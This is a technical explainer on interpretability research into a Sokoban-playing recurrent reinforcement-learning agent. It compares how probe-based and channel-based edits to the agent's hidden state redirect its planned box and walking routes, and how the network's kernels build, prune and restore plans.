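With these edits, the agent solved levels that it otherwise always failed. Bush and colleagues describe the effect as comparable to giving the agent thinking steps. The agent-only edit is especially informative because it contains nothing about the box. To benefit from it, the network has to connect the planned step into the corridor with the box that is about to block the way, and then choose a different push. A box-only edit supplies the correct push directly, so its success shows less about what the network can infer.

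In layer 2, agent-only edits were highly successful, while box-only edits did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, box-only edits worked much better than agent-only edits. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3. If so, adding the step into the corridor in layer 2 lets the network detect that the obvious push would block that step, but adding it in layer 3 is too late for this check. Box edits don't rely on the check. The team thinks the network updates its box routes in layer 3, so an edit there can change the push directly. Layer 3 might also restore the old push after a box edit in layer 2, which could explain why those edits fail.

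This division of labour is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Layer 3 feeds into layer 1 at the next tick, so a step added in layer 3 can still reach layer 2. Agent-only edits in layer 3 may do poorly mainly because the agent starts so close to the box that it makes the losing push before the information reaches layer 2. Box edits in layer 2 can also work. They succeeded in 72.7% of cases on Box-Shortcut levels, although the researchers also added "never" vectors along the short route there, and the agent may have had more time before the decisive push.

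### Favourable conditions

Redirection is easier on all these levels than in ordinary play. On a Box-Shortcut level, three of the four boxes are already next to their targets, so a new route for the fourth is unlikely to interfere with them. On a typical level, changing one box's route can block another box or leave the agent on the wrong side of a wall. Edits might therefore succeed much less often on levels from the Boxoban collection than on these purpose-built ones.

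The two routes on a Shortcut level are also similar: both solve it, and the one the agent has to switch to is only somewhat longer. The experiments don't show whether the agent would follow an edit that made it lose the level. If the network checks its plans, as Bush and colleagues believe, it might reject such an edit, and the success rates would then partly reflect how acceptable the new plan was.

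Repeating the intervention also helps. On the Shortcut levels, the researchers add the "never" vectors at every step until the episode ends, so the network never has a chance to return to the short route without interference. They stop adding the direction vector after the agent's first move along the long route, but by then the agent may have made a push it can't reverse. The results show that the agent follows a plan that researchers keep in place. They provide little evidence of how long the plan would last after a single edit, which depends on how the network recomputes its plan from the board.

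Repeated edits can also be stronger than α suggests, because the cell state retains part of each added vector when the next one is added. Suppose the forget gate keeps 80% of a value at each tick. After the three ticks of a game step, about half of the added vector remains. If the researchers add the same vector at every step, the total approaches about twice the size of a single addition, ignoring the network's other updates. An α of 1 in these experiments is therefore not necessarily equivalent to a single edit with an α of 1.

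The agent's design is also favourable. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* notes that its board-shaped memory is especially well suited to a game like Sokoban. Its team got similar edits to work in a few other networks, including one without recurrence, but those networks also kept the shape of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues also controlled their agent's later actions by using probes to edit its hidden state.

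## Precise edits at one square on hard Sokoban levels

Taufeeque and colleagues edited their agent on ordinary Boxoban levels, which are not designed to include a second route. They changed what the hidden state represented at one square and checked whether the agent did what the edit specified. Edits to a box's direction worked about half the time, even though some edits specified moves that would lose the level. Edits to the agent's own direction mostly failed, although the same kind of edit had succeeded more than 90% of the time on Agent-Shortcut levels.

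### The smallest change that reaches a chosen score

When the team added a fixed multiple of a probe's vector, the agent began to move at random. So they instead chose the score first and looked for the smallest change that would produce it.

Let h be all the activations that the probe reads at a square, which here include both the output and the cell state. Let p be the probe's weight vector for the wanted answer, such as "up". Ignoring a constant, the probe's score for that answer is p · h. The symbol α now means the target score, whereas in the Shortcut experiments it multiplied the vector. The task is to find the activations h′ closest to h for which p · h′ is at least α.

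The smallest change has to point along p, because any part of it at right angles to p would make it longer without affecting the score. So h′ = h + tp for some number t, and the new score is p · h + t‖p‖², where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of p's entries. Setting this equal to α gives t = (α − p · h)/‖p‖². If the score is already at least α, the smallest change is none at all. Both cases fit into one formula:

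h′ = h + (p/‖p‖²) max(0, α − p · h)

Suppose a square had only two activations, with h = (1, 0), p = (3, 4) and α = 13. The score starts at 3, which is 10 too low. Since ‖p‖² is 25, t is 10/25, or 0.4, and the edit gives h′ = (2.2, 1.6), with a score of exactly 13. Adding p itself would give (4, 4), with a score of 28, and would move the activations by 5 units instead of 2.

The two methods differ even more when researchers repeat an edit at every step. Adding p raises the score by 25 each time, regardless of the previous score. The constrained edit adds back only what the network has removed. If the score falls from 13 to 9 during a game step, the next edit adds 4, and if the score stays at 13, the next edit does nothing.

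Raising one score may not change the probe's output. If "up" rises to 13 while "right" is at 20, the probe still outputs "right" for that square. The team's formula sets a minimum for only one score, so a researcher may also have to lower the others, for example to zero, to change the output.

One of these adjustments can change the score set by another. Suppose the vector for "right" in the example is (1, 0). After the edit for "up", the score for "right" is 2.2. Bringing it to zero by the same method moves the activations to (0, 1.6), and the score for "up" drops from 13 to 6.4. In the opposite order, "up" ends at 13 but "right" ends at 1.56. This happens because the two vectors are not at right angles. If the vector for "right" were (4, −3), a researcher could set its score to zero without affecting "up". With the original vectors, the researcher has to solve both conditions together,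 which gives (0, 3.25). That is 3.4 units from the starting point, so the extra condition makes the edit considerably larger.

A small edit can still be unnatural, because the formula measures distance the same way in every channel, while a change of 0.5 may be routine in one channel and never occur in another. The size of the edit also depends on α. In the example, raising α from 13 to 63 increases the change from 2 units to 12. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a high α still made the agent act at random, while a low α could leave its behaviour unchanged. They tried a range of values for each probe and reported the results for the best one.

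### Success on ordinary levels

The probes were trained on hard levels, and the team tested the edits at positions from 1,000 medium levels, repeating each edit at every step. Each of the 8,000 cases had three alternatives to what the agent would have done. If the agent was going to push a box right, for example, the alternatives were up, down and left. The average score treats each alternative as a separate trial, for 24,000 trials in all. The best-case score counts a case as a success if any of its three alternatives worked.

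| Edited property | Probe's F1 score (%) | Average success (%) | Best-case success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent-direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to push | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

Another version of the paper gives 43.7% and 77.8% for box-direction, which doesn't affect the ranking.

With three alternatives per case, an average of 49.3% means that about one and a half of them worked on average. In 17.5% of cases, none did. For agent-direction, by contrast, the best-case score of 20.7% is very close to the maximum possible, which is three times the average, or 21.3%. So when an edit could redirect the agent at all, it usually worked in only one of the three directions. This may be because these edits succeeded only where the agent already had a reasonable alternative path.

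The next-box probe was slightly more accurate than the agent-direction probe, but edits with it worked less often. Perhaps the network never stores its choice of the next box in a form that later steps use, and the probe computes it from the planned routes and the agent's position. The network must determine the order somehow, because the box-direction arrows show where each box will go but not which box goes first. In *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of their paper on path channels, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) could not explain how the agent decides when to switch boxes.

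### Deadlocks and the best-case score

The team introduced the best-case score because the agent did not follow some edits that would have made the level unsolvable. When an edit directed a box against a wall from which it could no longer reach a target, the agent did not make the push. This partly answers whether the agent would follow a harmful edit, which the Shortcut levels could not test because both routes there led to a solution. An edit can change where a box goes, but apparently not when the new push would cause an obvious deadlock.

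Suppose the agent is about to push a box right. Pushing it up would trap it in a corner, and pushing it down would leave it against a wall with no target. If the agent follows an edit to "left" but ignores edits to "up" and "down", the average score is one success in three, while the best-case score is a full success. The average therefore counts two failures against the probe, even though the agent may have ignored those edits because the pushes were bad.

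But the best-case score is too lenient, because it ignores the two failed edits even when the cause is a poor probe or a badly chosen α. It also gives every case three chances, while a researcher who needs the box to go in one particular direction has only one. A clearer measure would leave out the pushes that cause a deadlock and average over the rest. Neither score shows whether the agent went on to solve the level, or what it would have done if the team had stopped editing.

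The network ignores deadlocking pushes, but it need not evaluate its plans to do so. Taufeeque and colleagues describe only simple deadlocks, which the network could recognise from the walls around the box. A learned rule against pushing boxes into corners would be enough, without predicting what happens later. A stronger test would use a push that looks harmless but blocks another box many moves later, as on the Cutoff levels. If the agent rejected an edit towards such a push, a simple rule about nearby walls could not explain it.

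### When the editing stops

The scores measure the agent's behavior while the researchers keep editing. Taufeeque and colleagues also stopped editing partway through. If the plan they had written in was worse than what the agent could find by itself, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. They give no exact rate, but they illustrate the effect on an almost empty level with a single planned box route.

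On this level, the team used the box-direction probe to write a route with unnecessary turns into the agent's plan. It repeated the edit on each of the first four steps, and the agent followed the route. On the fifth step, without the edit, the agent switched to a route with fewer turns. So the edit controlled the agent's pushes, but only while the team kept applying it.

A plan can last longer when the network has no better plan to replace it with. The team built another level with one box next to a target and two equally good paths from the agent to the box. Without an edit, the agent walked three steps to the right while the decoded arrows grew towards the box. Once the arrows connected, it turned around and took the left path. When the team wrote the arrows for one path into the hidden state on the first step only, the agent committed to that path at once. The edit worked equally well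 for either path.

Here a single edit at the start was enough, whereas four steps of editing had no lasting effect on the almost empty level. The quality of the alternative seems to matter more than how often researchers repeat the edit. But one edit concerned the agent's path and the other a box route, and each result comes from a single hand-built level. A better test would use many levels with two box routes and gradually lengthen one of them to measure how much worse a plan has to be before the agent abandons it.

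A plan may revert because the edit leaves contradictory information at other squares. Suppose the old plan takes a box three squares to the right, and an edit changes the first arrow to "up". The next two arrows still point right, on a path to the target. At the next tick, the network updates the edited square using its neighbours and the true board, which both support the old route. Later work traced the circuit that can rebuild a plan this way.

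This explanation fits edits at one square especially well. It fits the almost empty level less well, because the team wrote in more of the new route there and the agent still left it. Traces of the simpler route may have remained on squares the edit did not touch, or the network might have found that route again from the board. To separate these possibilities, researchers could erase the simpler route completely before writing in the new one, then check whether the simpler route returns.

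### Why agent edits worked on the Shortcut levels

The results for agent edits seem to conflict with those of Bush and colleagues, who redirected the agent on its way to the boxes more than 90% of the time. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Agent-Shortcut edits | Constrained agent edits |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 200 purpose-built levels with two routes | 1,000 medium Boxoban levels |
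| Edited squares | The whole short route and the start of the long one | One square |
| Method | Add a fixed vector | Make the smallest change that reaches a chosen score |
| Edited activations | Cell state | Output and cell state |
| Meaning of the label | How the agent enters a square | How the agent leaves a square |
| Success | The agent takes the long route and solves the level | The agent moves in the new direction |
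| Success rate | 90.1% to 98.8%, depending on the layer | 7.1% average, 20.7% best case |

Some of these differences should have made box edits less successful too, yet box edits did about as well in both studies. On Box-Shortcut levels they succeeded up to 80.6% of the time, close to the best-case figure of 82.5% on ordinary levels. The two percentages measure different things, so the match may be partly luck. Still, harder levels, a harder-to-edit network, or another general explanation can't easily account for the results, so something must have affected the agent edits in particular.

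The most likely cause is that the box routes often determine the agent's path. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it and move down, so the planned push determines the agent's direction at that square. An edit that changes this direction to "left" but leaves the box route alone contradicts the rest of the plan, and the network can restore the old direction from the box route. The agent has little freedom to take another path except when it walks between pushes.

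On Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent has this freedom because it chooses between the two routes before it pushes anything. The edits on Boxoban levels were not limited to squares where the agent had this freedom, so they included many where a planned push had already determined its direction.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this idea on the level with two equally good walking paths and on a similar level where the choice was between two routes for a box. On the first level, agent-direction edits made the agent commit to a path. On the second, box-direction edits made it commit to a route, but agent-direction edits did not. The network and probes were the same on both levels, so the type of choice must have made the difference. This supports the explanation, though they tested only one level of each type.

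The network's weights also support this explanation. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network copies planned box movements into the channels for the agent's movements. For example, one channel for moving down copies the pattern from a channel for pushing a box down and shifts it one square up, to where the agent will stand. They also say that the agent channels affect behaviour only when the agent isn't pushing a box. But they did not exclude pushes from their edit scores, so they have no separate success rate for walking. If the explanation is right, that rate should be much higher than the overall rate.

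The number of edited squares probably also matters. When Bush and colleagues stopped marking the short route with "never", agent edits became much less successful, while the success of box edits fell less. Much of the success on Agent-Shortcut levels therefore depended on marking the old path, which an edit at one square does not do. This is also the best available test of the idea that contradictory information at other squares undoes edits. However, the test covered only Bush and colleagues' agent, and nobody tried marking the old path with "never" on ordinary levels in the other study.

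The probes probably explain part of the gap. Taufeeque and colleagues argued in 2025 that they draw partly on channels that only correlate with the plan. In the worked example, the edit raised the score by 10, with 3.6 coming from the first activation and 6.4 from the second. If the network used only the first activation for its plan, almost two-thirds of the increase would do nothing to change the plan, even though the probe's score had reached its target. When the team edited agent channels directly, success rose from 20.7% to 53.2% in the same network and by the same best-case measure. For box edits it rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%, so the problem seems to have affected the agent probe much more than the box probe.

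This may be because information about the agent's path is spread across more channels. The team also trained sparse probes, in which most weights were zero. The sparse box-direction probe had 63 non-zero weights and an F1 score of 73.1%, while the sparse agent-direction probe had 121 and scored only 61.3%. A probe that draws on more channels is more likely to include some that the network doesn't use for planning.

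The measures of success also favour the Shortcut levels. Each has exactly one alternative route, which Bush and colleagues designed to work, and even random vectors sent the agent along it about 30% of the time. On an ordinary level, some of the three alternative directions lead into a wall or away from everything the agent needs to reach, so a low average is unsurprising. Nobody has scored both sets of edits by the same measure, so it isn't clear how much this contributes to the difference.

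No one has tested whether the remaining differences explain the gap. Bush and colleagues could predict how the agent enters a square more accurately than how it leaves, so their label, the direction of entry, may also work better for editing. They changed only the cell state, while Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the output, which feeds directly into the rest of the network. This might be why adding a fixed vector led to random moves in one study but not the other. The two networks also learned from different encodings of the board.

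Neither team tried its edits on the other's levels. Testing constrained edits at one square on Agent-Shortcut levels would show how much of the difference in success rates comes from the levels. Testing edits along a whole path on Boxoban levels, only where the agent is walking between pushes, would show whether their high success rate depends on the board having just two routes.

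## Editing the channels that hold the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues later found a way to reach the agent's plan without a probe. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, shows that single channels of the output h hold planned moves. The team calls these path channels. Each channel has one number for each square, so it forms a map of the board. In a channel for pushing boxes down, for instance, a strong activation at a square means the agent plans to push a box down from there. A researcher can edit such a map directly, whereas editing with a probe's vector changes many channels at once.

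### What each channel does

The three layers have 96 output channels in total. The team inspected all of them by hand and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What the activations mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in the channel's direction |
| Agent-movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions |
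| Next action at the agent's square | 4 | The next move, marked where the agent stands |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, marked on every square |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Information passes from the box channels to the agent channels, which also hold the agent's walks between pushes. The next-action channels then pick out the part of the path that starts at the agent's square. At the last tick, the pooled channels spread this move over the whole board, and the policy head reads it from them. The box channels are found in all three layers, but all eight next-action channels are in the top layer.

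To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from 17 simple features. Five described the current board, such as the positions of the boxes, and twelve described future moves. The predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.66 for box channels, 0.51 for agent channels and 0.48 for combined path channels. With only the five features of the current board, the correlations fell to 0.21, 0.13 and 0.23, so the path channels do contain information about the future. But with all 17 features, the correlation for the unlabelled channels was 0.40, not far below that for the combined path channels. The labels for the combined path channels, which make up half of the path channels, therefore have weaker support than the others.

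An edit also has to use the right sign. Some channels mark a planned move with a strongly negative number, so writing a move into them means lowering the activation.

### Squares that the agent uses twice

Suppose the agent has to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square. A map with one arrow per square can't show both pushes. To represent both, the network has separate short-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels, which cover steps 10 to 50. Seven of the 20 box channels and one of the ten agent channels are long-term.

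The team used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well the channels predict moves. AUC is the probability that a channel activates more strongly on a randomly chosen square where the move will happen than on one where it won't, so guessing gives 50%. Short-term box channels scored above 95% for the next 10 steps, and long-term channels approached or passed 95% for later pushes.

To see how the two kinds work together, the team looked at squares where the agent made some other move first and a downward move later. The long-term channels for "down" were already active before the first move. After it, the activation passed to the short-term channels, mainly through the gate that lets new content into the cell state. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, but the long-term channels take no part in this, so a later push can stay in memory without disturbing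 an earlier one.

This gives the plan some rough timing, even though probes could not read the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead. The box-direction probes' labels cover only the next push off each square, so an edit with such a probe cannot specify a second push. With the long-term channels, a researcher could in principle change the second push and leave the first alone.

### Changing the next move

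To test the labels causally, the team edited the channels at 10,000 game steps on Boxoban levels. In general form, its edits replace an activation x with

x′ = αx + b

where α and b are constants. With α = 1 this adds b to the activation, and with α = 0 it overwrites the activation with b. An edit counted as successful if it could make the agent take any of the alternative moves, which is the lenient best-case measure from the earlier probe experiments.

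| What the team edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Box-direction, with a probe | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent-direction, with a probe | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

The highest scores are the weakest evidence of planning. The pooled channels feed directly into the policy head, so writing "up" into them is almost the same as choosing the agent's move. The 99.7% score confirms that the team labelled these channels correctly. Editing a box channel is a stronger test of planning, because the network still has to turn the planned push into a move by the agent, and other computations can override the push before that happens.

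For boxes, editing the channels works only slightly better than using the probe. The ranges overlap slightly, at 84.2% to 88.4% for the channels and 80.0% to 85.0% for the probe. If both are 95% intervals from independent samples, the difference is 3.8 points, give or take about 3.3, which is weak evidence of a small advantage. Editing the agent channels as well raises the score by only 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

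The improvement for the agent's own direction is much too large to be noise. The 53.2% success rate probably also understates the effect of editing the agent channels, because it includes moves on which the agent was pushing a box. For example, if a third of the moves were pushes and these edits had no effect on them, the success rate on the remaining moves would be about 80%.

All these scores would be lower for a researcher who needs one particular direction. With three alternatives, a best-case score of 86.3% could go with an average anywhere from about 29% to 86.3%. The average for the box-direction probe was only 49.3%.

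Changing the next move is also a weaker result than changing a plan. On the Shortcut levels, Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent completed the other route and solved the level. Here the test ends after one move, and the agent might return to its old plan on the next. A changed push has lasting effects because it leaves a box in a different place, but the network could then be making a new plan for the new position instead of following one the researchers gave it.

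A better test would be to write a whole route into the path channels well before the first push, stop editing, and see whether the agent follows it. The team came close to this on one hand-built level, where it wrote most of two routes for the same box into the starting hidden state. The agent completed both and chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. So a route in the hidden state can lead the agent to make a choice it normally wouldn't, though one level isn't enough to tell how often this works.

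### Clearing the channels' memory

The edits show that the path channels influence the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the agent needs what these channels have stored over many steps.

At each game step, the researchers replaced the activations in a group of channels with activations from a fresh run, in which the network started from a hidden state of zeros and received only the previous board. The replaced channels therefore contained what the network can compute from that board in three ticks, but nothing from earlier boards. This is less disruptive than setting the channels to zero or to their average, because the network itself computes the new values for nearly the same position.

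Clearing all 59 path channels in this way lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for clearing the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels could account for some of the difference, so the team also cleared a random 37 of them. This lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the drop from clearing the 37 other channels.

These drops seem to be relative to the normal solve rate, since the team elsewhere describes solving no levels as a drop of 100%. The agent solves 76.6% of medium levels when unedited. On this reading, it would solve about 32% with the path channels cleared, 69% with the others cleared, and 45% with 37 path channels cleared.

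The agent keeps some ability without memory in the path channels, probably because many levels need little preparation. The network also runs for another three ticks on the current board after each replacement, and the other 37 channels keep their memory. Among these, the next-action channels build up their signal over time, and the agent seems to use some of the unlabelled ones mainly on harder levels.

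The test shows where the important memory is, but not that the planned route is the important part of it. About half of the path channels are combined path channels, whose contents are less clear. Clearing only the 30 box- and agent-movement channels, and then only the 29 combined ones, would help separate their effects. Some of the damage may also come from mixing plans of different ages. When the team clears 37 path channels, a three-tick-old plan is left alongside the remains of a much older one, and the two may conflict.

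### Do probes find the plan or something that predicts it?

*Interpreting learned search*, the earlier version of the paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, concludes that edits based on channel labels are more effective than edits with the earlier probes. It still describes some of those probes as causal and credits Bush and colleagues with finding "a causal representation of the plan". The scores for box routes support this, because a direction with no causal role could not produce them. Edits with the box probe changed the agent's move in 82.5% of cases, almost as often as edits to the channels. In layer 3, they also redirected boxes on the Shortcut levels much more often than random vectors did.

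The agent-direction probe is more doubtful. It predicted the direction fairly well, but edits with it succeeded less than half as often as edits to the agent channels. The two methods differ in more than their choice of channels, since the probe edits changed both h and c at one square. But the box edits differed in the same ways and their scores were nearly equal, so these other differences probably don't explain most of the gap.

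An edit loses much of its effect when the probe reads activations that the network doesn't use for its plan. Training doesn't penalize this, because a copy of the planned move that no later layer uses predicts the move just as well as the original.

Bush and colleagues found signs of such copies in another version of the agent, DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and makes one tick per step. Probes read box-direction well in layers 6, 7 and 8. They were slightly more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but box edits worked much better in layer 6. The team suggests that the agent can represent its box routes in all three layers while changing them in only one.

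The offsets between the channels and the board may add to the problem. Taufeeque and colleagues found that only four of the 20 box channels store a planned push exactly at the square it starts from. One channel for upward pushes stores it one square higher, so its activation at a given square shows whether the agent will push a box up into that square from below. Boxes often keep moving in a straight line, so a probe can learn to use this activation to predict where the box will go next. But raising the activation there changes the plan for the square below. Researchers can correct for the offset when they edit channels, but not when they use a probe that reads a single position.

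The offsets can't be the whole explanation either, because three of the ten agent channels line up with the board, a slightly larger share than for the box channels. If offsets were the main problem, the box probe should have done just as badly. Probing each channel at its corrected position would show how much the offsets matter.

Researchers who try to steer language models have run into similar problems. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a probe's weight vector with a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The cosine between them was only 0.25 to 0.46, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. If behaviour responds only to the part of an edit that lies along the difference of averages, more than half of an edit along the probe's vector has no effect on behaviour. That edit can be 1.3 to 1.5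 times as large before it causes the same side effects, which makes up for only some of the loss. Predictions based on this assumption closely followed the shape of the measured results, with correlations from 0.91 to 1.00.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to the directions where changes most affect later activations. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially. The same method might help with the agent-direction probe in Sokoban, since it would remove much of what has little effect on the network while keeping the convenience of a probe.

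Choosing a different direction doesn't always help, though. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing an edit in language models that, much like a DRC, run the same layers repeatedly. These included using a probe's weight vector and the difference between the average states for successful and unsuccessful answers. None consistently changed the success rate on new questions. The tests were small, and getting a question right is a much less specific target than pushing a box left.

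Path channels need causal tests as much as probes do. Taufeeque and colleagues say they are confident that the unlabelled channels affect the agent's actions only through the short-term path channels, because several of the short-term channels predict the next action with an AUC above 99%. But this infers cause from prediction, which they warned against in their 2024 paper when they discussed probes. An unlabelled channel could influence the action by another route while the short-term channels still predicted the action almost perfectly. To rule this out, the team would have to change the unlabelled channels while holding the path channels fixed.

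### Cell state or output?

Bush and colleagues redirected their agent by editing only the cell state c. In the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, c seems to matter much less. Averaging c lowered that agent's performance by only about 21%, while averaging h left it unable to solve any level. These results are compatible, because testing whether edits to c can redirect an agent is different from measuring how much its performance drops when c is averaged.

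The ablation tests whether the agent needs the information in c during normal play, while an edit tests whether the agent responds when that information changes. If c and h hold similar copies of the plan, the agent can manage with only one of them and still respond to a change in the other. Taufeeque and colleagues report that c and h look very similar in their network.

An edit to c also affects h directly. At the next tick, the forget gate keeps a fraction f of the edited value, the network adds new content, and the result determines the output through h = o ⊙ tanh(c). For example, if a channel has c = 0.2 and o = 0.9 and there is no new content, adding 1 to c raises the next output from 0.14 to 0.67 when f = 0.8, but only from 0.02 to 0.11 when f = 0.1. The edit would therefore need to be much stronger when f = 0.1. When f = 0.8, it needs to last in c for only one tick, because the convolutions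 then take the changed output as input and can pass the new move to other squares and layers.

The forget gate could therefore explain why the same edit works better in one network than in another. Replacing this gate's values with their average barely affected the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, which shows only that the agent rarely needs to vary how much of the old cell state it keeps. The average value may still let a good deal of that state through.

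The 100% loss for h probably exaggerates how much h and c differ as stores of memory. Averaging any gate except the forget gate was just as damaging, even though the network recomputes these gates at every tick and they carry no memory. Averaging them breaks the computation itself, and averaging h may do some of the same damage.

The two agents may also differ in where they keep their plans. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for an eighth as long, and it solves 97.3% of unfiltered test levels, compared with 99.3% for the other. Perhaps it relies more on c. Averaging c and h in Bush and colleagues' agent would test this. In the other agent, researchers could make the same edit to c alone and then to h alone. If editing c worked about as well as editing h, the small drop in performance from removing c would mean only that the agent has a second copy of the plan.

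## Why some edits last and others are undone

An edited value does not simply stay in the Sokoban agent's memory. Since their agent depends so little on the cell state c, Taufeeque and colleagues approximate a tick as

h ← o ⊙ tanh(μ + i ⊙ u)

where μ is a constant. The network computes o, i and u anew at every tick from the board and the most recent outputs h. The plan in h after a tick is therefore one that the convolutions have just written, and a plan that researchers put there lasts only if the convolutions write it again. The approximation isn't exact, but it means that the fate of an edit depends mainly on the convolutions' weights, and the team has worked out what many of those weights do.

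### How each tick rebuilds the plan

New paths start in the encoder. Because the encoder is linear, the team could merge it with the weights of each gate into a single kernel, nine squares wide, that maps the board image directly to the gate. In a channel for pushing boxes right, this kernel activates squares just to the right of a box, where the push would move it. It also activates squares just to the left of a target, from which the push would move a box onto the target. The encoded board enters every layer at every tick, so the network can restore these short pieces of path after an edit removes them.

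Plan-extension kernels then lengthen the pieces. These are patterns in the recurrent weights that connect path channels at neighbouring squares. Suppose the channel for "right" is active at one square. A forward kernel raises "right" on the next square to the right, where the box will be after the push. A backward kernel raises it on the square to the left, from which a push to the right would bring the box to the original square. Other kernels handle turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a path normally turns only when something stops it from continuing straight.

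Because the kernels encode where a box ends up after each push, Taufeeque and colleagues regard them as part of a transition model, a representation of how actions change the game. The agent learned it from reward alone.

One convolution can lengthen a path by only one square in each direction. But the network has several channels for each direction, spread over three layers, so a path can grow by several squares in one game step. On a 20-by-20 level, paths reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within the first four steps.

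The extension kernels don't end a path on their own, and even on a finished route they spread activation beyond the target and the box. The encoder and the channels that mark targets cancel this extra activation with negative values, and walls produce negative values too. The network deletes completed moves in a similar way. When the agent or a box appears in a new position, the encoder adds a value there with the opposite sign to the plan, which removes the arrow that the agent has just followed.

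### Pruning dead ends

The extension kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones. When a path runs into a wall, the negative value there lowers the activation on the previous square of the path, then on the one before that, and so on. The kernels that built the path can therefore also remove it, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a form of backtracking.

The team followed the planning process on a 20-by-20 level with a dead end. A path grew backwards from the target to a junction and continued straight on, because the kernels for straight paths are stronger. It then turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative values spread back from the second wall and weakened the path at the junction. This pruning allowed a new path to grow along the other branch and meet the one coming from the box. When the team made the values at the wall positive, the pruning stopped and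 the network planned a route straight through the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested this on 512 levels. They found moments when a planned square's activation fell by more than half in one step, after a neighbouring square in the same channel had turned negative. They then replaced the negative value with a positive one of the same size. The planned square kept its activation in 85.1% of cases (±5.0 points) in long-term channels, but in only 48.9% (±3.3 points) in short-term channels. They attribute the lower figure to negative values that serve other purposes in the short-term channels, such as suppressing competing directions and preventing deadlocks.

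The 85.1% figure is good evidence for pruning, but it is probably somewhat too high because a positive value beside a planned square strengthens that square through the extension kernels. The square might have kept its activation even when something other than the negative value had weakened it. Setting the negative values to zero would avoid this problem.

### Choosing one direction

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down, with no wall blocking either route. Both routes appeared in the path channels during the first game step. By the end of the next step, only "down" remained active at the box's square.

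The network chooses through a winner-takes-all mechanism. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, while each channel strengthens itself, so a small lead grows from tick to tick until only one direction remains. On this level, "down" had the lead because the weights make it strengthen itself slightly more than "right" does. Setting the kernels between the two directions to zero left both routes active.

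This mechanism appears early in training. To track it, the team compared how strongly the channels for each direction excite themselves with how strongly they excite channels for other directions:

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The result is +1 when every direction supports itself and inhibits the others, and −1 in the opposite case. It stayed close to −1 for roughly the first 10 million training steps and reached +1 at 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. Four more copies of the agent that the team trained separately also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed clear mutual inhibition. The agent that Bush and colleagues edited trained for much longer than 19 million steps, so it probably has the same mechanism, but this study did not examine its weights.

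### Keeping a long path alive

A path's activation fades as the path grows. The agent learned on boards ten squares wide, including the outer walls, where routes are too short for this to matter. To run it on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final layers with a small probe that reads the next move. They then tested it on zig-zag levels, where the agent must push boxes through a series of long lanes. It solved these levels up to 15 by 15 and failed on all larger ones, no matter how many thinking steps it was given.

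Activation in the path channels fades as the plan gets longer. On a 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level, the plan could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. If each square passed on 90% of its activation, for example, only about 21% would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 90% to 108%, so the path would no longer fade, and the tanh would keep the values from growing without limit.

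Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent kernels, which read the hidden state rather than the board, by 1.2. They report that the agent then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and the dead-end level up to 40 by 40, having previously failed the dead-end level at 30 by 30. The paper's main text, however, gives the factor as 1.4 for the largest size. Scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

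Larger factors can make the plan too persistent, because stronger weights help every path last, including wrong ones. In one run on the 40-by-40 level with a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop that pruning could not remove, while activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. The network has to maintain a good plan over many ticks but still discard a bad one, and this balance also affects whether an edited plan lasts.

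### A toy model of a lasting edit

A single equation can illustrate this balance. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from the network. Suppose a box has a short route and a long one, and let x be the lead of the short route, from −1 when only the long route is active to +1 when only the short one is. At each tick, x changes to

x′ = tanh(2x + b)

The 2 stands for winner-takes-all, which enlarges any existing lead. The constant b is the support that the short route gets from the board.

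With b = 0.2, x has two resting points, where another tick changes nothing. One is near 0.97, with the short route in the lead, and the other is near −0.93, with the long route in the lead. A tipping point lies between them, near −0.20. If an edit leaves x above the tipping point, x returns to about 0.97 and the edit is undone, but if the edit takes x below it, x settles near −0.93 without further editing.

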